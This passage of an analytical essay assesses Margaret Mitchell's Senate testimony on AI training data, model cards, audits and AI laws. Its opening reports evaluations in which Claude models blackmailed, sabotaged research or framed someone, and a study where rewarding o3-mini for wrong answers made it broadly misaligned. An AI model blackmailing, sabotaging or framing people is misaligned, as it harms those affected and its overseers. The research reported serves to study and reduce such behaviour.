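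The researchers then wrote new stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories were about blackmail, but adding a large set of them, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

They also compared several kinds of fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

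| Data added | Approximate size | Average rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

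The results support Mitchell's point that data can strongly change behaviour. But examples that closely resembled the test helped only a little, while a much smaller set of quite different conversations almost solved the problem. Picking the dataset more similar to the test would therefore have been a mistake.

The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on what a model was trained on earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents and then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values.

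### Learning from rewards

Mitchell's analogy leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for some responses and not others. The model can learn a behaviour this way without any example of it in the training text. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving wrong answers in a few subjects, and it became more broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning it sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona, which suggests that the rewards had brought out something it had learned in pre-training. But a developer who examined only the training text would have missed the rewards that caused the change.

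AI systems have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so those proofs can't have been in their training data. Mitchell could answer that the data included many other proofs and the methods they use. But a model might also build a new kind of cyberattack from ordinary programming knowledge. If that knowledge counted as "similar content", so would much of the data, and finding it would give little warning.

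Her claim is therefore most useful for specific facts, where removing the source from the training data can remove the ability. It is much less reliable for a model's character or for new combinations of what it has learned. Controlled experiments are still the best way to find out how training data affects behaviour. Nearly all the evidence against her simpler predictions comes from the kind of research she asked for.

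### General-purpose models

In her appendix, Mitchell calls "general purpose" a myth, or a way of not being clear. She writes that developers collect text from many sources, and that it happens to contain many tasks. Calling the resulting model "general" means only that nobody has specified those tasks.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Mitchell doubted that the idea was clear and gave no date. She suggested building models for specific tasks instead, because developers could analyse their inputs and outputs more rigorously and keep the models within the areas where they were meant to help. *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, a 2025 position paper she co-wrote, develops this view. It criticises researchers for using the promise of generality to put off deciding what a system is for.

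Today's models seriously challenge the word "myth". By late 2026 the same model could write software, translate, advise on medical questions and help to prove new theorems. Developers did not have to name each task in advance, and users clearly value that. A model built for specific tasks would be easier to test but would lack much of what makes these systems useful.

Mitchell's point about testing has held up better. Claude 4's safety training worked in conversations but didn't carry over to tool use, according to Kutasov and colleagues. People couldn't tell from the label "general" that tool use needed its own safety training. A developer can accept that a model has broad abilities and still list its important uses and test each one.

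### Abuse images in training data

Blumenthal applied the argument about data to child sexual abuse. He cited a December 2023 report from the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had found thousands of known abuse images in the datasets AI companies use, and connected it to Mitchell's written warning that a model can probably reproduce what is in its data. He also cited a survey by Thorn, a group that works against child exploitation, in which one in ten preteens and teenagers said friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other children.

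Mitchell answered that analysing data was not a norm in AI culture. She said she had tried to invent ways to find problematic content in datasets, but that "it falls on deaf ears".

Harris said that companies had made no serious move to take Stable Diffusion 1.5 down from Hugging Face until a few weeks before the hearing, when he contacted them for an article. After Runway removed its copy, users uploaded dozens more. He believed that Hugging Face had signed a voluntary agreement to keep abuse material out of AI models, and he used the case to argue that such agreements don't work.

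In her reply, Mitchell described a legal "bind". Possessing these images is a crime, so a researcher who looks for them may break the law by finding them. She wanted the government's help to search lawfully. She also suggested that the government could help Common Crawl, an organisation that collects much of the web text used in AI, check its data before releasing it.

Developers can partly check training data for child abuse images without anyone looking at the pictures. Earlier in the hearing, Harris had described digital fingerprinting, which gives each known image a unique identifier that software can compare. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset in the Stanford report, had released a cleaned version a few weeks before the hearing, after comparing its links with lists from child-protection organisations. This method can't find images that nobody has reported. Even removing every abuse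 image might not stop an image generator from producing new ones, because it can combine what it has learned separately about children and about adult sexual content.

Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still on Hugging Face in 2025. By then, lawmakers had begun to address Mitchell's problem of searching training data. In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill under which NIST would write voluntary guidance on screening datasets, and developers who followed it would get some protection from liability. That November, the UK government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection groups test whether models could produce abuse images. The British proposal dealt with what models can generate, so it would not by itself solve the problem of searching their training data.

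### Consent and pay

Mitchell also wrote that creators should not have their work used in training data without pay or credit, and that existing law gave them no suitable remedy. She wanted grants for building datasets on fair terms and support for metadata standards that let creators attach a record of ownership to their work.

When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about journalism, Mitchell said that developers should at least compensate journalists whose work they use. She knew many who had lost their jobs, and she worried that AI-written articles would spread one system's biases and make the news blander. She also worried that editors might accept a machine's wording too readily.

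She added that models trained on old articles can provide information only about the past. That is less true of systems that can search the web, since they can use facts missing from their training data. But those systems still need somebody to report the news, so web search strengthens her case for paying journalists.

In her testimony, Mitchell doesn't say how to price one article among billions of documents, or how much data developers would have left if they used only work whose creators had agreed. The filtering experiments don't settle the second question, because O'Brien and colleagues removed less than a tenth of their documents and a consent requirement could remove far more.

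### Money for the research

Mitchell wanted research grants, money for NIST and support for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers outside the richest companies access to computing power and data. She wanted the grants to support work on privacy, among other problems, because software can easily find email addresses in a dataset but confuses phone and social security numbers with dates, page numbers and mathematics. She also wanted work on invisible watermarks and on AI's use of energy and water.

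The results have been mixed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American computer science, started a NAIRR pilot in January 2024 and invited bids in 2025 to run a longer-term operations centre. The White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress rejected most of that cut. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which Mitchell had told the senators could help analyse training data, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is unclear from these decisions how much money reached the research on training data that she considered most neglected.

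Some of that research has happened anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic published two of the most informative studies, so her complaint that industry had neglected the subject is less true than it was in 2024. The filtering experiment did have government support, but from Britain. It was the work of researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

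Outsiders still can't study the pre-training data of most commercial models. Vetter and colleagues had to substitute an open collection of web pages because the developers of the models they tested had not disclosed their pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material from their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

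## What companies would have to document, show and answer for

Mitchell proposed countering this kind of secrecy with a legal duty to document and disclose. In her written testimony, she calls transparency an "extrinsic value", meaning it matters because it helps people achieve other things. For example, a company that has to publish how well its system works for different groups has a reason to fix unfair results before publishing. Other researchers can also check the company's claims, and people can find out sooner who is responsible when something goes wrong.

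A company could publish every test result and still not be accountable to anyone, although Mitchell sometimes writes as if transparency brought accountability. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, described accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to a body that can question them, judge their answers and perhaps impose consequences. Mitchell writes that transparency "provides legal recourse when people are harmed", but a document helps an injured person in court only if the law gives them grounds to sue.

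### The foresight chart

Mitchell wants developers to start by working out whom a system could affect, and her written testimony includes a chart to help them. The columns list users and affected people, both intended and unintended. The rows list intended uses, unintended uses (the system wasn't developed for them, so the results are unpredictable) and out-of-scope uses (the system won't work for them). She recommends that regulation empower developers and auditors to fill in every cell.

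Here is the chart for a hypothetical system that reads chest scans for lung cancer. Its developers designed it for hospitals that screen adults over 50, with a radiologist checking each result.

| Use | Intended users | Unintended users | People it is meant to affect | Other people it affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended: screening adults over 50 | Radiologists find cancers earlier | Clinic staff without radiology training accept its mistakes | Patients start treatment sooner, or have needless biopsies after false alarms | People whose old scans trained the system never agreed to it |
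| Unintended: other patients and purposes | Radiologists try it on 30-year-olds | An insurer looks for reasons to refuse applicants | Younger patients get results that nobody has tested | Applicants lose cover because of a scan taken for another purpose |
| Out of scope: other images | A radiologist submits a brain scan | A worried person uploads a phone picture of an X-ray | A patient with a brain tumour gets a clear result | A relative trusts the home result and doesn't urge a visit to the doctor |

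Mitchell counts both malicious users and people the developers overlooked as unintended users. The two groups need different safeguards, since training would help the clinic staff but wouldn't stop the insurer. Her chart also labels the whole row of intended uses "beneficial technology", which is too optimistic because a needless biopsy harms an intended patient during the intended use.

Mitchell reports no comparison between teams that used the chart and teams that didn't. Her worked example is her February 2024 article in *TIME* about Google's Gemini, which had drawn people of colour as Nazi-era German soldiers. She wrote it after the images had caused an outcry, so the article is better evidence that the chart can sort known problems than that it can predict new ones. The chart also suits a cancer scanner better than a chatbot, whose uses could fill thousands of rows.

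### Measuring each group separately

The groups and uses in the chart then determine what developers should measure. Mitchell asks for disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance for each group instead of one average. She uses cancer detection to explain why the choice of metric matters. Suppose the developers of the invented scanner test it on 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

| | Women | Men |
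| --- | --- | --- |
| Have cancer | 50 | 50 |
| Cancers found | 30 | 45 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy people correctly cleared | 930 | 930 |
| Accuracy (all correct results ÷ everyone) | 96% | 97.5% |
| Recall (cancers found ÷ all cancers) | 60% | 90% |

The scanner misses 20 of the women's cancers and only five of the men's, yet its accuracy is almost the same for both groups. Accuracy barely reflects the difference because most people are healthy, and a test that told everyone they were healthy would be 95% accurate. Specificity, the share of healthy people the test correctly clears, would not show the difference at all, because it is 97.9% for both groups.

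Mitchell therefore asked Congress not to write "accuracy" into law and to require whichever metrics matter most for the task. This is good advice, but someone still has to choose the metrics, and a company could choose those that make its product look best. Recall is also less reliable when groups are small. With 50 cancers in each group, the gap between 60% and 90% is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the developers also split the results by age and ethnicity, some groups might contain only two or three cancers, and a single missed tumour would change the recall greatly.

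### Model cards

Model cards put such results where users can find them. Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), with nine sections:

- details of the model
- intended use
- factors that could affect performance, such as groups of people, equipment and surroundings
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
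- caveats and recommendations

The paper asked developers to report results for combinations of factors as well as single factors, because a model can work well for women and for older people overall but fail older women. In one sample card, for a system that detects smiles in photographs, the "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The paper let developers give only basic information about training data if they couldn't share more. It acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of the people who write it.

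By 2024, Mitchell wanted documentation for every stage of development. Dataset cards would cover data preparation, while model cards and system cards would cover training, evaluation and deployment. For large deployed systems, she also wanted companies to document their analysis of harms and risks before development began.

Blumenthal told the hearing that model cards were "now common across the tech industry". Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 75,000 models on Hugging Face for *What's Documented in AI?* (2024) and found cards for fewer than half, though the models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads. Most cards described training, but fewer than one in five had a section on limitations or on evaluation, the kinds of reporting Mitchell designed the format to encourage.

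### Graded disclosure and closed audits

Mitchell proposes that companies give some information to the public and the rest to accredited parties under a non-disclosure agreement. This is her answer to companies' frequent objection that documentation would give their secrets to competitors. She warns regulators not to get drawn into arguing about the problems of publishing all training data when they could ask for it privately.

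In her written testimony, Mitchell compares this to financial auditing. An outside auditor under NDA would check whether the training data complies with licences, copyright and standards on malicious content, whether the company has tested for misuse and for unequal effects on different groups, and whether it has traced how the data affects the system's behaviour. At the hearing, she suggested that government staff could work inside a company under NDA and "lift the hood", according to Hendrix's transcript.

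She also described how Hugging Face sets different levels of access to models and datasets. Users may have to give personal information, or show a certificate that they have completed some training, before downloading one.

Senator Padilla asked about the US AI Safety Institute's new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Mitchell said that independent testing could catch companies making misleading claims about how well their technology works. She was concerned that someone might pose as a researcher to misuse a model.

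Toner expected much of the testing to happen in private. She thought this was reasonable, but said it would make it difficult for outsiders to judge whether the testing was any good. She advised Congress to ask the institute directly whether it had the contracts, money and staff it needed.

Mitchell's proposal doesn't solve this problem, because the public would have to trust the auditor instead of the company. Auditors could reduce it, without having to reveal trade secrets, by publishing what they examined, what the company refused to show them, and what they concluded.

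The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, proposes a similar arrangement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license private auditors, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* explains that auditors would report to CAISI and to any state attorney general who opted in. It mentions no public version of the audits. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that wasn't independent, but each developer would still choose its own auditor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a government-run system might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading laboratories.

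### What companies must show

Mitchell's most general advice on regulation is that requiring companies to show results may work better than telling them how to build their systems. For instance, a law might require a company to demonstrate that its system performs fairly and let its engineers choose the method. As an example of how dictating methods could go wrong, she said at the hearing that if a law banned developers from inferring people's gender, they might be unable to prove that a model doesn't discriminate by gender.

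Her own proposals don't completely follow this rule. Requiring companies to study foreseeable harms before development regulates how they work, even if they use a document to show they complied.

She told Blumenthal that privacy showed how a goal could encourage invention. People had once thought mathematical guarantees of privacy impossible, she said, but researchers found a way once they had the goal. She was apparently referring to differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. The idea is to add random noise to the results of an analysis so that they reveal very little about any one person. In its basic form, it guarantees that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S:

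Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′ is in S]

The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

The history only partly supports Mitchell. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a database that answers too many questions too accurately allows an attacker to reconstruct most of it. Researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, in response to problems like this, without an order from any regulator. The law mattered more for its adoption. The US Census Bureau has a legal duty to keep people's answers confidential, and it used differential privacy for the 2020 census after finding that its older methods were vulnerable. Officials still had to decide how much accuracy to give up, because stronger privacy (a smaller ε) requires more noise.

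Fairness is harder, because reasonable definitions of it can conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version of this in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova published a related proof in 2017. Suppose lung cancer were twice as common in women, with 100 cases per 1,000 women and 50 per 1,000 men. A new scanner finds 80% of cancers in both groups and gives false alarms to 10% of healthy people in both:

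| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 95 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 47% | 30% |

The scanner is fair by two measures and unfair by a third. Its developers can't equalise all three unless the disease is equally common in both groups or the scanner makes no mistakes. If a law only required companies to "show fairness", they could choose the definition they already met, so lawmakers or regulators would have to choose one for each use. Cancer was equally common in the first scanner's two groups, however, so its developers can't use the proofs to excuse its unequal recall.

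Congress has a bill that follows Mitchell's rule fairly closely. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, contains few detailed technical standards, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Large developers would hire auditors to certify that the developers follow their own published safety frameworks. For very large developers, licensed organisations would also assess whether the framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The second check matters because a company could easily comply with a weak framework it wrote itself.

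### Recourse and liability

Mitchell asks what people should do when AI harms them and who is at fault, and she hopes that regulation can give them some recourse. But she doesn't propose a liability rule, or discuss whether victims should have to prove negligence or how to divide the blame between a system's developer and the business that uses it.

Harris was much more definite, telling the senators that the law should hold AI companies liable for their products. He also mentioned a law professor's proposal for a malpractice regime covering AI engineers. When Kennedy asked why existing law wasn't enough, Toner answered that nobody knew how to allocate responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system. She said many experts thought liability had worked badly in software security, the closest precedent. More hopefully, she later said that rules making banks pay for credit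 card fraud had led them to invent better security. Those rules also fit Mitchell's principle, since they changed who bore the loss and left the choice of technology to the banks.

Documentation could help a court assign fault. If the first hypothetical scanner missed a woman's tumour, she might blame the developer, the hospital or the radiologist. A hospital that had read about the 60% recall would struggle to claim ignorance. The developer would be harder to defend if it had advertised only the 96% accuracy. But disclosure could also protect a developer that revealed a serious flaw and sold the system anyway, which Mitchell's testimony does not rule out.

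The proposed federal audits have a similar weakness. The draft Great American AI Act would make auditors immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. By contrast, investors can sue financial auditors, whom Mitchell used as a model for AI auditors. The draft would leave common-law remedies in place, so victims could still try to sue the developer. In its review of a leading AI developer's policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that liability for severe harms would create consequences for breaching the blueprint's other duties, but that the blueprint offered only one principle on liability.

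Congress has moved furthest on intimate images. As of 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. A bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue had passed the Senate, while a broader bill to let people sue over discrimination by AI had only been introduced.

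### The laws compared

Several measures since the hearing cover parts of what Mitchell wanted:

| Measure | Who it covers | What they disclose | Who sees it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | A summary of training data, including its sources, types, approximate size, and any copyrighted or personal material | The public | Signed September 2024; in force since January 2026 |
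| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Intended uses and restrictions; from the largest, a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The public, with redactions; state officials receive incident reports | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers that offer these models in the EU | A summary of training data, plus technical documentation | The public sees the summary; regulators and companies that build on the model can get more | Applies to new models since August 2025; older ones have until August 2027 |
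| NIST's documentation outline | Anyone who chooses to use it | Suggested contents for dataset and model documentation | The user decides | Voluntary; outline released in 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Developers of the most advanced models, with audits for those above $500 million in revenue | Release reports, safety frameworks and audits | The public sees reports and frameworks; CAISI sees audits | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

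AB 2013 comes closest to Mitchell's request for documentation of training data. It covers fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and she had warned that companies may claim to be open about "training data" when they mean only the smaller fine-tuning sets. But the law requires only a high-level summary and contains no penalty of its own. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. Mitchell's graded approach might have avoided some of that objection, because companies could have given the sensitive details to an auditor.

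The EU uses graded disclosure more fully. Its July 2025 template for the public summary requires providers to name their main public datasets and the top 10% of web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The EU's AI Office can request more detailed documentation, which it must keep confidential.

None of these measures requires companies to publish how well their models work for different groups of people, which was the main purpose of model cards. The closest rule is in a separate part of the EU's AI Act, which requires the instructions for high-risk systems to describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate". SB 53 and the Great American AI Act concentrate on catastrophic risk, so a company could comply with both while its model worked badly for women.

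The federal draft could even reduce disclosure about training data. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office that includes AB 2013 among those laws. The draft also includes a NIST pilot for a documentation template. Among other details, the template would give the date when a model's training data ends, which is much less than AB 2013 requires.

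The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would override state law more narrowly. Its sponsors list "model cards", Mitchell's term, among the bill's requirements in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold like this can miss dangerous models trained with less computing power, and it leaves out most systems that make decisions about loans, jobs or medical care. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

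Two other bills deal directly with training data. The Office of Rep. Beyer's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026) would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set requirements for public information about that data. The TRAIN Act would help copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether developers trained AI on their work. Steptoe listed the TRAIN Act as introduced in both chambers, with no further progress.

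### Whether companies disclose more

The best evidence on disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which a team led by Stanford researchers scores major developers out of 100. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data, the computing power they used, and how their models affected people after release.

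The researchers had revised the criteria and added new companies, so the fall doesn't exactly measure how the same companies' behaviour changed. But some developers in both editions also scored much lower, including Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value documentation more than consumers do.

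These scores support Mitchell's view that voluntary disclosure is unreliable. They can't show whether legal requirements work better, because the 2025 edition came out a few weeks before AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect.
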